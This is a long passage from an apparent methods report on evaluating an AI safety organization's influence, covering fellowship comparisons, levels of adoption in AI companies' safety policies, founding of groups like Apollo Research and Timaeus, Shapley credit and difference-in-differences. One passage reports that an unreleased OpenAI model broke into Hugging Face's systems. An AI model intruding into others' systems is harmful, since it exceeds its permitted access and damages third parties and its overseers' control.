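Even a perfect study of this kind would not show how many people a fellowship added to its field. Suppose employers will fill 80 posts, and 100 fellows and 100 near-misses compete for them. Without the fellowship, each group would get 40 posts. With it, the fellows get 50 and the near-misses get 30. The study would correctly show that fellows were 20 percentage points more likely to get a post, but the field would have 80 people either way.

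The comparison also measures the effect of being accepted rather than rejected, whereas an organization's effect should be measured against what would have happened if it had never existed. Rejection can itself do harm. In the Dutch study, people who narrowly missed a grant were much less likely to apply for the next one, and not because they had left academia. If rejection from a fellowship similarly discourages people who would otherwise have entered the field, the gap between fellows and near-misses will overstate the fellowship's contribution.

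Other effects make the gap too small. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026) urges programmes to direct the people they turn down towards other opportunities and ways to improve their skills. An organization that did this well would look less effective in the comparison because it would also help the applicants it narrowly rejected. The gap would also shrink if rejected applicants went on to study a neglected problem they had first learned about from the application form. The comparison leaves out anyone who takes up the problem after reading the agenda paper but never applies for anything.

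## Concepts that appear in AI developers' safety policies

Some of the people an organization influences will never apply to its fellowship because they already work at an AI company. If they adopt its ideas, those ideas may appear in the company's public safety policy. This could matter more than dozens of citations, since a policy can delay the release of a model, but it could also amount to one word in a list of risks. An evaluator therefore has to record how far a company has adopted a concept, not just whether it has.

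### Five levels of adoption

| Level | Name | Test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mention | The term or a clear equivalent appears in the policy |
| 2 | Definition | The company explains the term well enough for readers to tell what it covers |
| 3 | Threshold | The company describes a capability or event that would call for stronger measures |
| 4 | Commitment | The company promises to do something itself when a model reaches the threshold |
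| 5 | Practice | The company has acted on the promise, and outsiders can see that it did |

The evaluator codes one concept in one version of one policy at a time and keeps the passage that justifies the level. A concept that doesn't appear gets a zero. The first test, whether the concept appears, has to allow equivalent terms because companies often coin their own. For example, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses "Critical Capability Level" for what Anthropic calls a capability threshold.

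The levels are ordered but not evenly spaced. Adding a definition may take an afternoon, while acting on a commitment can take a company months. An average level would therefore mean very little, and it is better to report how many companies have reached each level.

### Two current policies

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the capabilities that could make a model severely dangerous. OpenAI sorts them into Tracked Categories, which have thresholds, and Research Categories, which need further work. Long-range autonomy is a Research Category, so it can't get higher than level 2.

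Cybersecurity is a Tracked Category and reaches a much higher level. Its upper threshold, Critical, covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI promises safeguards for such a model during development as well as before release, which is level 4. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, concluded that the company's new Astra model was the first to meet this threshold. OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards, and its *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release on 3 September.

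This looks like level 5, but some of the delay had another cause. That summer, a different unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both the break-in and the early evidence about Astra as reasons for pausing some of the company's training for two weeks. OpenAI might have paused after such an incident even without a policy. The extra safeguards for Astra are better evidence because OpenAI explicitly linked them to the threshold, but OpenAI itself judged them sufficient.

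Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, is harder to code. A model would cross the policy's threshold for automated research if it could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubled in speed and automation was a plausible reason. This threshold is clearly level 3. The policy then lists recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" on its own, so they don't count as a commitment. It also lists Anthropic's own plans, including published risk reports that at least one independent outsider reviews. But some of these plans come from a roadmap whose goals Anthropic describes as "not hard commitments".

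Two careful coders could therefore choose level 3 or level 4, depending on which sentence they read. A reasonable rule is to code the strongest sentence that binds the company and record any conditions separately. Under this rule, automated research is at level 4 because of the risk reports.

Anthropic's policy of May 2025 covered cyber operations, but version 3.4 has no threshold for cyberattacks. The subject appears in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic wrote to meet its legal obligations. Anyone who compared only the first two documents would wrongly conclude that Anthropic had dropped the subject, so an evaluator has to search all of a company's policies, not just the best known.

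### How frontier safety policies spread

Both documents are frontier safety policies, in which a company sets out how it will test its most advanced models for dangerous capabilities and what it will do if it finds them. METR, a nonprofit that runs such tests, says it introduced the concept in 2023. If so, this may be the clearest case of an outside organization changing what AI companies put in writing. However, METR's concept is a kind of document, whereas a dedicated organization will more often want companies to add a particular risk to their existing documents.

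Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. Google DeepMind's followed on 17 May 2024, according to its *The Frontier Safety Framework*. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the latest version, describes it as the third. That month, sixteen companies at the AI Seoul Summit, an international meeting of governments and AI companies, agreed to publish such policies, and four more have since joined them. The December 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve published policies.

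An index on METR's website, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, covers the other eight companies. Six had published no such policy, IBM had only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. So about a year and a half after Seoul, 60% of the companies that made the promise had kept it.

METR's count of twelve companies with frameworks is probably still about right. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a review by a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, collected evidence on nine companies until June 2026. It found frameworks at five, all already among METR's twelve. Of the six companies without a framework in METR's index, Mistral and Z.ai (which METR lists as Zhipu) still had none. The institute didn't check the other four, so the true number could be slightly higher.

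The count also depends on how much of the concept a policy must contain to count as adopting it. METR found safeguards for deployment in all twelve policies, but capability thresholds in only nine, with none in those of Naver, Cohere and Nvidia. If thresholds are essential to the concept, as METR's description suggests, nine companies had adopted it and the other three had a looser version.

Dedicated organizations can also use METR's list of the threats in each policy. The most common are biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. The list has no entry for risks from AI agents interacting with each other, so an organization working on that problem would start with little or no coverage in the policies, which would make a change easy to notice.

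### Tracing the cause

Twelve policies after METR introduced the concept don't show that METR caused them. There are at least three other explanations, and each predicts somewhat different evidence:

| Explanation | Evidence it predicts |
|---|---|
| METR's influence | METR drafts older than the policies, credit to METR, wording that METR used first, records of meetings |
| Developers' own safety teams | Company drafts older than METR's, thresholds based on each company's own research |
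| Government pressure | New policies soon after summits and laws, contents that follow official texts |
| Imitation of competitors | Policies that resemble a rival's more than METR's drafts, changes that pass from one company to the next |

These explanations can be true together. Evidence helps distinguish them only if it is much more likely under one than under the others. For example, an evaluator might think METR and imitation are equally likely to be the main cause of some later policy. A structure like that of earlier policies might be 90% likely if METR was the cause and 80% likely if the company copied a rival. Finding it would move the odds only from 1:1 to 9:8 in favor of METR, so it is hardly worth looking for. An unusual phrase that appears in a METR draft and in no earlier policy might be 30% likely if METR was the cause and 3% likely if the company copied a rival. Finding the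 phrase would move the odds from 1:1 to 10:1, but not finding it would move them only to about 7:10.

Much of the public evidence does little to distinguish between the four explanations. *All the labs AI safety plans*, an overview of the policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, concludes that all three have similar "bones", which we would expect under any of the explanations. Google DeepMind describes its framework as informed by a "broader conversation" about such documents. This makes a purely internal origin unlikely, but the conversation could equally have been with METR, rival companies or governments.

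The evidence is strongest for the first policy, which Anthropic announced in 2023. Anthropic credited METR, then called ARC Evals, with originating the framework that inspired its approach. This is better evidence than METR's own account because Anthropic had less to gain. Credit for the idea helps METR's reputation and probably its fundraising. Still, Anthropic might have written something similar without METR. It had its own safety researchers, and two months earlier it had been one of seven companies to make voluntary safety commitments to the Biden administration.

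The timing of the later policies suggests that government pressure prompted them. Nine of the twelve came after Google DeepMind's, and so around the time of the Seoul summit or later. But METR may have influenced these nine through the summit, where companies promised to do what a few of them were already doing. If officials modelled the commitments on those existing policies, METR deserves some of the credit for the nine. If governments would have asked for similar documents anyway, it deserves much less. Early drafts of the Seoul text would help to settle this, and an evaluator might obtain some of them through freedom of information requests.

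METR has also written example policies and offers on its website to help companies that are considering one. The examples are public, so anyone can compare their wording with that of later policies. METR's meetings and emails with companies are mostly private, as are the companies' internal drafts, so the evaluator would have to interview the people who wrote the policies, and should ask where the ideas came from before mentioning METR.

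On this evidence, METR probably made the first policy appear sooner and shaped its contents. Its effect on the other eleven is much less certain, and nobody has published the evidence needed to estimate it.

### When the law requires a policy

A company that publishes a safety policy voluntarily presumably saw some reason to do so, but that inference no longer holds once the law requires a policy. California's Senate Bill 53, which METR quotes, requires large developers of frontier models to write, publish and comply with a framework that covers, among other things, how they set thresholds for catastrophic capabilities. In Europe, companies can sign a code of practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act. Signatories must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that their model has not yet reached.

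The effect is already visible in Anthropic's documents. Signatories of the European code must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic's compliance framework of March 2026 covers the same four. Anthropic's voluntary policy has no thresholds for cyberattacks or manipulation. The company says it wants to keep that policy focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritizes most, and that it deals with laws such as SB 53 separately.

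Anthropic now addresses manipulation by AI, but this is poor evidence that an organization dedicated to preventing such manipulation persuaded anyone at Anthropic. To claim credit, the organization would have to show that it had influenced the European code, which may well be a better use of its time than lobbying companies one by one. The Cooperative AI Foundation, for example, gave input on the code.

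Evaluators should therefore record whether the law required each passage, and credit the organization with influencing a company only where the company went further than the law required. This will be difficult when a company puts its required and voluntary commitments in one document. Meta's framework covered cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks when METR described it in December 2025, and the April 2026 version added loss of control. By then the American and European compliance deadlines were near. Meta may have added it because it changed its mind about the risk or because its lawyers advised it to.

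Legal requirements also change how to estimate METR's effect through the earlier voluntary policies. If California and the EU would have required such documents anyway, METR made them exist sooner, by about two years for the earliest. If legislators got the idea from the voluntary policies, METR may have had a lasting effect on far more companies than it advised. This is plausible because SB 53 resembles the voluntary policies, but the legislators could also have drawn on risk management in other industries.

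Even a legal requirement may let a company decide how strict its policy is. SB 53's provision on thresholds requires developers to describe how they define and assess them, but does not set the thresholds themselves. A developer could comply by choosing a threshold so high that none of its models would reach it for years.

### Weaker promises in the same documents

The number of policies can stay the same or rise while their contents weaken. In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic publicly committed not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless it had measures that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause if those measures weren't ready. Anthropic now makes some of its promises conditional on other developers doing the same.

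It argues that a careful company that stops alone will be overtaken by careless ones and lose its influence over what happens next. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no company could slow down by itself without help from regulators. OpenAI provided a small counterexample a few months later, when it paused for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. This shows that a leading company can stop some of its work for several weeks without being overtaken, though perhaps not for a year.

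Whether the new version is weaker overall is debatable. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that Anthropic did not lower any existing protections, and the company added risk reports and outside review. But it gave up a promise about future models, which would have been the most burdensome part to keep.

The Future of Life Institute reported in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided their pledges to pause. One of its reviewers thought Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks "across the board", but the dates don't entirely support this. The reviewers criticized OpenAI's updated framework for letting the company adjust its requirements if competitors behave less carefully, and OpenAI published that version in April 2025, ten months before Anthropic's change. If one company copied the other, Anthropic may have copied OpenAI.

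Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) cautions that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. This is a good reason to be careful with the institute's grades for companies. It matters less for the pause pledges, because anyone can compare two versions of a policy.

A count of policies wouldn't reveal any of this, because all four companies still have one. In December 2025, METR credited eight companies, including these four, with conditions for halting development, by which time OpenAI's looser version was already the current one. The coding scheme does better if the evaluator codes every version rather than recording only the highest level a company has ever reached. Anthropic's changelog lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them from 2026,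 so an evaluation can go out of date within weeks.

In July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that such policies could and would "easily be discarded once they become inconvenient" (*AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*). The four companies have so far rewritten their policies instead of discarding them, and not every change has loosened them. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would revise its framework again. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) links the revision to what OpenAI's models could now do. OpenAI said it needed a broader approach that built on the existing one, and it had already extended its monitoring to more of its training.

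The people who carry out a policy matter as much as its text. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team remains. If the report was right, the company reached its first Critical designation within weeks of breaking up the team, which would suggest that the work had moved elsewhere. An evaluator who wants to code level 5 should ask who does the work now and how many people do it.

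### Policies and research

A concept can appear in many policies without a research field growing around it. Nine companies had capability thresholds by the end of 2025, and a threshold is of little use unless someone can test whether a model has crossed it. Yet the two conference counts described earlier included only 55 and 11 papers on evaluating dangerous capabilities. The counts miss some work, because companies publish test results when they release models and METR publishes on its own website. But much of this work depends on access to unreleased models, which only the companies can give, so a few dozen employees could do all the testing that the policies call for while almost nobody else entered the field.

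The evaluator can check for this by looking at who does the research behind a policy. If a company's tests use methods from universities or independent groups, its policy has probably created some demand for outside work. If the company designs and runs every test itself, the organization behind the concept has changed how one company operates. That may be very valuable, but it has not yet created a field of people working on the problem. New groups formed to do the testing would be much better evidence of a field, especially if their money came from someone other than the organization or the companies.

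## Independent groups founded on the same problem

Apollo Research, a London group that tests AI models for deception, is one of the few outside organizations doing the kind of work safety policies call for. When it launched in 2023, Apollo compared itself with ARC Evals (now METR), which tested for a wider range of dangers in less depth. Apollo argued that a second team would be worth having even if both did the same work.

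An independent group founded on the same problem is much stronger evidence of a growing field than a citation. Its founders give up other jobs for years and have to persuade staff to join and funders to pay, while a researcher can cite an agenda paper in a minute and never think about it again. If the group no longer needs the organization that first promoted the problem, the work will probably continue after that organization closes. But new groups are rare. A dedicated organization might see two or three in five years, so one founder's change of mind can alter the result.

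### What to record

For each group, the evaluator should record when it started, its founders' ties to the organization, who funded it, what it set out to study, and whether it was still studying that two or three years later. The table gives these details for Apollo and for Timaeus, which uses singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of learning, to study how structure forms in neural networks during training. *Marius Hobbhahn*, MATS's profile of Apollo's founder, places him and Timaeus's founder in the same MATS cohort. MATS is a general training programme, but an organization dedicated to one problem could keep the same record.

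| | Apollo Research | Timaeus |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | May 2023 | October 2023 |
| Founder's earlier tie | Marius Hobbhahn, MATS fellow in winter 2022–23 | Jesse Hoogland, MATS fellow in winter 2022–23 |
| Early money | Starter funding, then $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy | $142,000 through Manifund, a grantmaking platform |
| Agenda | Detecting deception in AI models | Singular learning theory applied to alignment |
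| After two years or more | Became a company with outside investors in January 2026 | Was recruiting for late 2025 |

Whether a group outlasted its first funding is more informative than whether it survived for two years, because the first grant may cover three. Four months after its launch, Timaeus had enough money to last until October 2024. It later advertised a research post starting in October or November 2025, so it had outlasted that funding by about a year. It had help from a much larger funder, receiving $1,557,000 in January 2025, according to Good Ventures' *Timaeus*.

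Groups that close should stay in the record, along with the reason. Otherwise the survival rate will always be 100%.

### Tests of independence

Few groups are wholly dependent or wholly independent, so an evaluator can grade each one on four tests:

| Test | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | The organization pays most of the costs | The organization's main funder pays most of the costs | Most of the money comes from people with no tie to the organization |
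| Staff | The group's leaders still work for the organization | Its leaders are former staff or fellows | Most of its leaders never worked or trained there |
| Governance | The organization appoints the board or can close the group | Its staff advise the group or sit on the board | It has no role |
| Choice of questions | The group works through the organization's agenda | The group adds questions of its own | The group sets its own agenda, even where the organization disagrees |

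The four grades shouldn't be averaged, because a group that does well on three tests but gets all its money from the organization will still close when the grants stop.

At its launch, Timaeus was closely tied to people at MATS. It listed four main backers of its first grant, including Ryan Kidd, then co-director of MATS, and Evan Hubinger, who had mentored Hobbhahn there and also advised Timaeus. Timaeus was much more independent of MATS in its choice of questions, because its agenda came from Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne. But Timaeus would get a low grade on the same test in an evaluation of Murfet's own research group, since it was working through his agenda. It was still collaborating closely with that group four months after launch.

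Apollo's grades changed over time. It began under a fiscal sponsor, a charity that handles money and legal duties for a new project. Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was leaving its sponsor to become a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose, and had raised money from investors. Donors still pay for some of its research and governance work. One of its three board seats is for a director who is independent of both the company and its funders and is allowed to put the mission first.

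This made Apollo less dependent on donors, but investors can draw a group away from its original problem. In 2023 Apollo worried about the incentives that selling products would create, and it now has a team building tools to monitor AI coding agents. These tools may well help catch deceptive models, but an evaluator interested in deception research should ask each year how many of Apollo's staff work on it.

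Governance ties are easy to miss because they often consist of one person holding roles at several organizations. Kidd, now chief executive of MATS, sits on the boards of two other AI safety organizations and advises five more, none of which would appear in a list of MATS's grants. However, an adviser has far less power than a board member, and experienced people with no such ties would be hard to find in a small field.

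### What two founders said

MATS's 2024 alumni survey included an optional question about other impactful outcomes of the programme, with founding an organization as the first example. One unnamed respondent made the same claim as Hobbhahn, that Apollo would not exist without MATS. The respondent who wrote about Timaeus, presumably Hoogland, was more cautious, writing that the influence of MATS was very hard to judge, that something like the agenda would probably have come into existence anyway, and that "we probably accelerated it by more than a year".

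If Hobbhahn is right, Apollo would not exist without MATS. Some of its work might still have been done, because Hobbhahn was already a safety researcher, ARC Evals was already testing models, and some of Apollo's staff might have studied deception elsewhere.

Hobbhahn also says that founders need to know and trust each other, and that MATS helped by letting people see each other's research and get to know each other before they committed to anything. Apollo's launch announcement says that many of its team had worked together before. If they met at MATS, that supports his account, but if they were already working together before the winter of 2022, MATS was probably less important. To check, an evaluator could interview his co-founders separately and look at old funding applications, which might show whether he had already planned an organization.

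The claim about Timaeus is harder to interpret. "We" might mean the founders of Timaeus. If so, the claim is that Timaeus accelerated the agenda, which doesn't tell us how much MATS accelerated Timaeus. Murfet is the best person to ask. His papers and grant applications from before he met Hoogland would show whether he was already turning towards AI safety.

Other answers suggest that respondents found the question difficult. The founder of PRISM Eval said MATS had sped up the outcome by more than six months, but also that possibly no version of it would have happened otherwise. Someone who had organized two conferences chose "probably no version", "less than six months" and "more than six months", perhaps thinking of the two events separately. A better survey would ask founders for the probability that their group would never have started without MATS, and for their best guess at the delay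 if it had still started.

These founders are also a selected sample. To be quoted, a fellow had to start a group, answer the survey (fewer than half of alumni did) and be among those whose answers MATS chose to publish. People whose groups had failed had less reason to list them as impactful outcomes. MATS later used Hobbhahn's statement in a call for applications, where it was unlikely to quote a founder who thought the programme had made no difference.

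The counts have a similar problem. In an earlier call, MATS said that 10% of its alumni from before 2025 had co-founded "active" start-ups, a figure that leaves out any that had closed. Kidd gives the same 10% for alumni who founded organizations or teams, a broader category. A list of every group that fellows started, including the failures, would resolve this. The evaluator could then ask all the founders the same questions.

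Comparing fellows with narrowly rejected applicants is impractical because founding a group is so rare. If 10% of fellows and 5% of the rejected applicants founded one, a study would need about 430 of each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. MATS trained only slightly more fellows than that in its first four years.

### What an earlier start is worth

Suppose a programme helps a group start with four researchers, and the group adds two more each year. Without the programme, it would have started a year later. It might then have stayed a year behind, or caught up at once because its funder was ready to pay for a larger team.

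| Researchers in each year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total researcher-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 40 |
| Without the programme, always a year behind | 0 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 28 |
| Without the programme, catching up at once | 0 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 36 |
| Without the programme, no group | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Over five years, the earlier start adds 12 researcher-years if the late group would have stayed a year behind, and 4 if it would have caught up. Creating a group that would not otherwise have existed adds all 40, three to ten times as much. The difference grows the longer the group lasts.

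A founder who isn't sure which of these is true can assign a probability to each. If there is a 40% chance that the group would never have existed and a 60% chance that it would have stayed a year behind, the expected gain is about 23 researcher-years (0.4 × 40 + 0.6 × 12).

The numbers are smaller for Timaeus, which had six people four months after its launch and, according to McAleese's list, eight in 2025. If MATS led the whole group to start a year earlier, it added roughly six to eight person-years of work by 2025, minus whatever the same people would have done on the subject anyway.

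### When two parties claim the same group

In its launch announcement, Apollo said it had enough money to get started but was $1.4 million short for its first year. According to Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research*, Apollo received a start-up grant of $1,535,480 the following month. MATS and Open Philanthropy can therefore both claim credit, since Apollo might not exist without the MATS programme and might have been much smaller without Open Philanthropy's grant.

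In the simplest version of this, the programme and the funder were both necessary for all 40 researcher-years in the example. As with the two causes of bioethics' growth, each then has a counterfactual effect equal to the whole result, so their claims add up to 80 researcher-years, twice the actual total.

The Shapley value, from the mathematical theory of cooperation, divides the credit so that the shares add up to the total. Imagine that the parties join one at a time, and note how much each adds when it joins. A party's Shapley value is the average of what it adds over all the possible orders:

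φ(i) = (1 ÷ n!) × Σ [v(S with i) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of parties, S is the set of parties that joined before party i, and v is the result a given set could achieve without the others. The sum runs over all n! orders. With one programme and one funder, the first to join adds nothing and the second adds 40. Each comes second in one of the two orders, so each gets 20.

Now suppose a second funder would have paid if the first had not. The group needs the programme and either funder:

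| Order of joining | Programme adds | First funder adds | Second funder adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programme, first funder, second funder | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Programme, second funder, first funder | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| First funder, programme, second funder | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| First funder, second funder, programme | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Second funder, programme, first funder | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Second funder, first funder, programme | 40 | 0 | 0 |
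| Average | 26.7 | 6.7 | 6.7 |

The counterfactual measure credits the programme with 40 and the first funder with nothing, even though that funder paid for everything. The Shapley value credits the first and second funders with 6.7 each, although the second paid nothing, because the method treats the two as interchangeable.

In *Shapley values*, Sempere (2019) argues that people who each try to maximize their own counterfactual impact can achieve less together. Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. They can jointly fund a project worth 15 units of good, or separately fund two projects worth 10 each. Each can claim a counterfactual impact of 15 for the joint project, so both prefer it, even though the separate projects would produce 20 in total. Their Shapley values are 7.5 each for the joint project and 10 each for the separate ones, so maximizing Shapley value would lead them to fund the separate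 projects.

The opposite mistake can happen when people are substitutes. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, and if either would have done so without the other, each had a counterfactual impact of zero. The Shapley value gives each of them half the credit. Sempere adds that the Shapley value is the only measure with a few attractive properties, including equal credit for equivalent parties and shares that add up to the total.

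Alice and Bob's problem is real, but they could also solve it by talking to each other and comparing 15 with 20. The main objection to the Shapley value is that a fair division of past credit can be a bad guide to what to do next. In the example with two funders, the first could move its money to a different group and the field would lose nothing, because the second would step in. Its Shapley value of 6.7 is therefore too high as a measure of what the field would lose. When there is only one funder, its value of 20 is too low, because the field would lose all 40 researcher-years if it left.

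Calculating the Shapley value also requires the result for every possible combination of parties, but only one combination occurred. Three parties can form eight combinations, counting the one with nobody in it, and ten can form 1,024. Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, accept the Shapley value in principle for projects that succeed only when enough people contribute, but think it requires far more information than evaluators of aid ever have.

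Even with perfect information, the credit each party receives depends on whom the evaluator counts as a party. If the group's founders count as a third necessary party, the programme's credit for the same work falls from 20 to 13.3. Sempere acknowledges this problem. In his invented example of a vaccination campaign, a charity's credit falls from 250,000 vaccinations to about 45,000 when he treats the government as ten agencies instead of one.

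The counterfactual is probably the better measure for evaluating one organization, as long as the evaluator names the other parties that were also necessary and nobody adds up different organizations' claims. The Shapley value makes more sense for a funder with several grantees that all claim credit for the same new group.

### One funder behind many groups

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, has funded Apollo, Timaeus and MATS. Coefficient Giving and its partner foundation, Good Ventures, gave about 65% of the cash donations listed in MATS's *Financial Transparency* for 2024 and 96% for 2025 ($20.0 million of $20.9 million).

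The rest of AI safety also depends on Coefficient Giving, though less heavily. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists about $566 million from the main funders in 2025, of which Coefficient Giving gave $409 million, or 72%. The figures are rough, and some of the money may be counted twice or have funded work on other catastrophic risks. Coefficient Giving's share could fall to a little over half in 2026 if the other funders give as much as Manifund expects.

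If three groups working on the same neglected problem share a funder, their founding is weaker evidence that three sets of people independently judged the problem worthwhile. Suppose a funder would back a new group 60% of the time if its problem is promising and 20% of the time if it isn't. One decision to fund is then 3 to 1 evidence that the problem is promising. If three funders decide separately and all say yes, the evidence is 27 to 1 (3 × 3 × 3). If one funder decides that the problem is promising and then funds three groups, the evidence is still only 3 to 1. Real cases usually fall in between, because the founders also had to choose the problem.

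Sometimes a funder chooses the problem before the founders do. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving launched Project Tailwind, which invites founders to start AI safety organizations and gives them a list of initiatives it wants to fund. Grants start at $200,000. If a group takes up a topic from the list, its existence is partly evidence of what Coefficient Giving wanted. Founders who were working on the problem before the list appeared are better evidence of independent interest, and so are groups that found money elsewhere after Coefficient Giving turned them down.

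A group can also look more independent than it is when its funders have different names but share a donor. Dustin Moskovitz, one of the two main donors behind Coefficient Giving, is also providing about $29 million of the $63 million in grants that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round. A group with grants from both has passed two separate reviews, which is some evidence in its favor, but it could lose both grants if one donor lost interest in AI safety.

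## Comparing the field with similar fields that had no such organization

All four indicators can rise for reasons unrelated to the organization. A field has no rejected applicants to serve as a comparison group, so the nearest equivalent is a group of similar fields in which nobody founded a dedicated organization.

Ochiai and Matsuo (2025), in *A Causal Inference Approach for Quantifying Research Impact*, point out that a before-and-after difference also includes the general trend and anything else that changed in between. If researchers published 10 papers on a problem in the year before an organization opened and 60 in its fifth year, attributing all 50 additional papers to the organization would include any that might have been published without it.

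Difference-in-differences removes the general trend by subtracting the growth of comparison topics. If similar topics without an organization grew from 10 papers a year to 40 over the same period, then:

effect = (60 − 10) − (40 − 10) = 20

The trend accounts for 30 of the additional papers, which leaves about 20 of the 60 that may be due to the organization.

The subtraction depends on the parallel-trends assumption that, without the organization, its topic would have grown by as much as the comparison topics did. Nobody can test this directly, because the organization did exist. Evaluators instead check whether the topics grew at the same pace before it opened. A long period of similar growth makes the assumption more plausible, but even after a decade of it, the topics' growth can diverge for reasons unrelated to the organization.

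Growing "by as much" can mean adding the same number of papers or growing by the same percentage. Suppose the organization's topic grew from 5 papers to 30 while the comparison topics grew from 10 to 40. The organization's topic gained 25 papers and the comparison topics gained 30, so the effect in absolute terms is −5 papers. In proportional terms, the comparison topics quadrupled. Quadrupling 5 papers gives 20, so the effect is +10 papers. The proportional version usually makes more sense for young topics, but an evaluator should choose between the two before seeing the result, or match topics on size as well as growth so that the choice matters less.

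### Topics that won a prize

No one seems to have published such a comparison for a dedicated AI safety organization. Even for science in general, *Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields* describes the best ways to grow a new field as unclear. The closest template is a study of scientific prizes, which also draw attention to particular topics.

In *Scientific Prizes and the Extraordinary Growth of Scientific Topics*, Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2020) collected data on 405 prizes awarded 2,900 times between 1970 and 2007. They linked each prize to the topics on which the winner had published at least ten papers, which gave them 11,539 prizewinning topics in 19 disciplines.

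For each of these topics, they found up to 40 others in the same discipline with a similar history and chose five as matches. They compared the histories on six measures, including the number of papers, citations and new entrants, for the year of the prize and each of the ten years before it. That makes 66 comparisons between the prizewinning topics and their matches, and none showed a significant difference. Ten years after the prize, the two groups were far apart:

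| Measure | Prizewinning topics compared with matched topics |
|---|---|
| Papers | 40% more |
| Citations | 33% more |
| Citations of the topic's leading scientists | 25% more |
| Scientists continuing to work on the topic | 55% more |
| New entrants | 37% more |
| Star scientists from the wider discipline | 47% more |

The gap opened in the year after the prize and had reached 17–30% by the fifth year, depending on the measure. Almost half of the new entrants were publishing for the first time, so the growth in prizewinning topics didn't come only from established scientists switching topics.

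Jin and colleagues also ran a placebo test, checking whether the matched topics grew abnormally after the prize year, when they shouldn't have. Such growth would probably have meant that something other than the prize was affecting the discipline, but they found none. Funding didn't seem to explain the gap either. Among 2,853 topics with grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the prizewinning topics had no more NIH funding than their matches before the prize, and their funding stayed level afterwards.

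Even so, the three researchers say they tested for "non-causal statistical relationships", and they leave firmer conclusions to new data or natural experiments. They are right to be cautious, because prize committees don't choose topics at random. A committee may know that a topic is about to take off, perhaps because everyone at the last conference was talking about it, even though its publication record still looks like those of the topics it was matched with. The growth was larger when the prize rewarded recent work, which could mean either that prizes steer people towards new ideas or that committees are good at spotting them.

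The study is more discouraging for anyone evaluating a single organization. Only 60% of the prizewinning topics outgrew their matched topics, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Averaged over 11,539 topics, this is a very clear result. But even if prizes caused the whole average gap, about two in five prizewinning topics would appear not to have benefited.

### Deep learning and interpretability

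Ochiai and Matsuo applied difference-in-differences to topics within AI. They took 2012 as the start of deep learning because a neural network did unusually well in an image recognition contest that year. They compared the five years before with the five years after. The treated group was papers that a database had tagged with "neural network", and the comparison group was every other paper in the same research field at the same AI conferences.

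They estimated that deep learning raised publication by 42% in computer vision and 35% in natural language processing, but by only 4–6% in four other fields, for an average of 16.35% across all six. They made the same estimate for interpretability, starting in 2016, when the paper on LIME, a popular method, came out. The average was 5.26%, so they concluded that deep learning had 3.1 times the impact of interpretability.

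These estimates are weak because the parallel-trends assumption failed in most fields. Ochiai and Matsuo tested it for deep learning on data from 2002 to 2011 and named only classical AI as an exception, where the estimated effect was 5%. The large figures for vision and language may therefore include growth that was already under way. Ochiai and Matsuo acknowledge this and suggest that better matching would make the results more reliable.

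Researchers who switch fields distort the comparison. When a vision researcher moves to neural networks, the treated group gains papers and the comparison group loses them, so both changes widen the gap. The ratio of 3.1 is also doubtful. Ochiai and Matsuo describe using a proportional formula for deep learning and an absolute one for interpretability, so unless that description is mistaken, they divided one kind of quantity by another.

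An evaluator would face the same difficulties when comparing papers on a dedicated organization's problem with all other AI safety papers. Many of the organization's recruits will come from those other subjects, and research on a new problem seldom grows at the same pace as research on an established one.

### Weighting the comparison topics

Synthetic control tries to build a better comparison when no single topic is a good match. The evaluator takes a weighted average of several topics, choosing the weights so that the average follows the organization's topic as closely as possible in the years before it opened. The evaluator then keeps the weights fixed and sees whether the two separate afterwards:

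gap in year t = Y(t) − Σ w(j) × Y(j, t)

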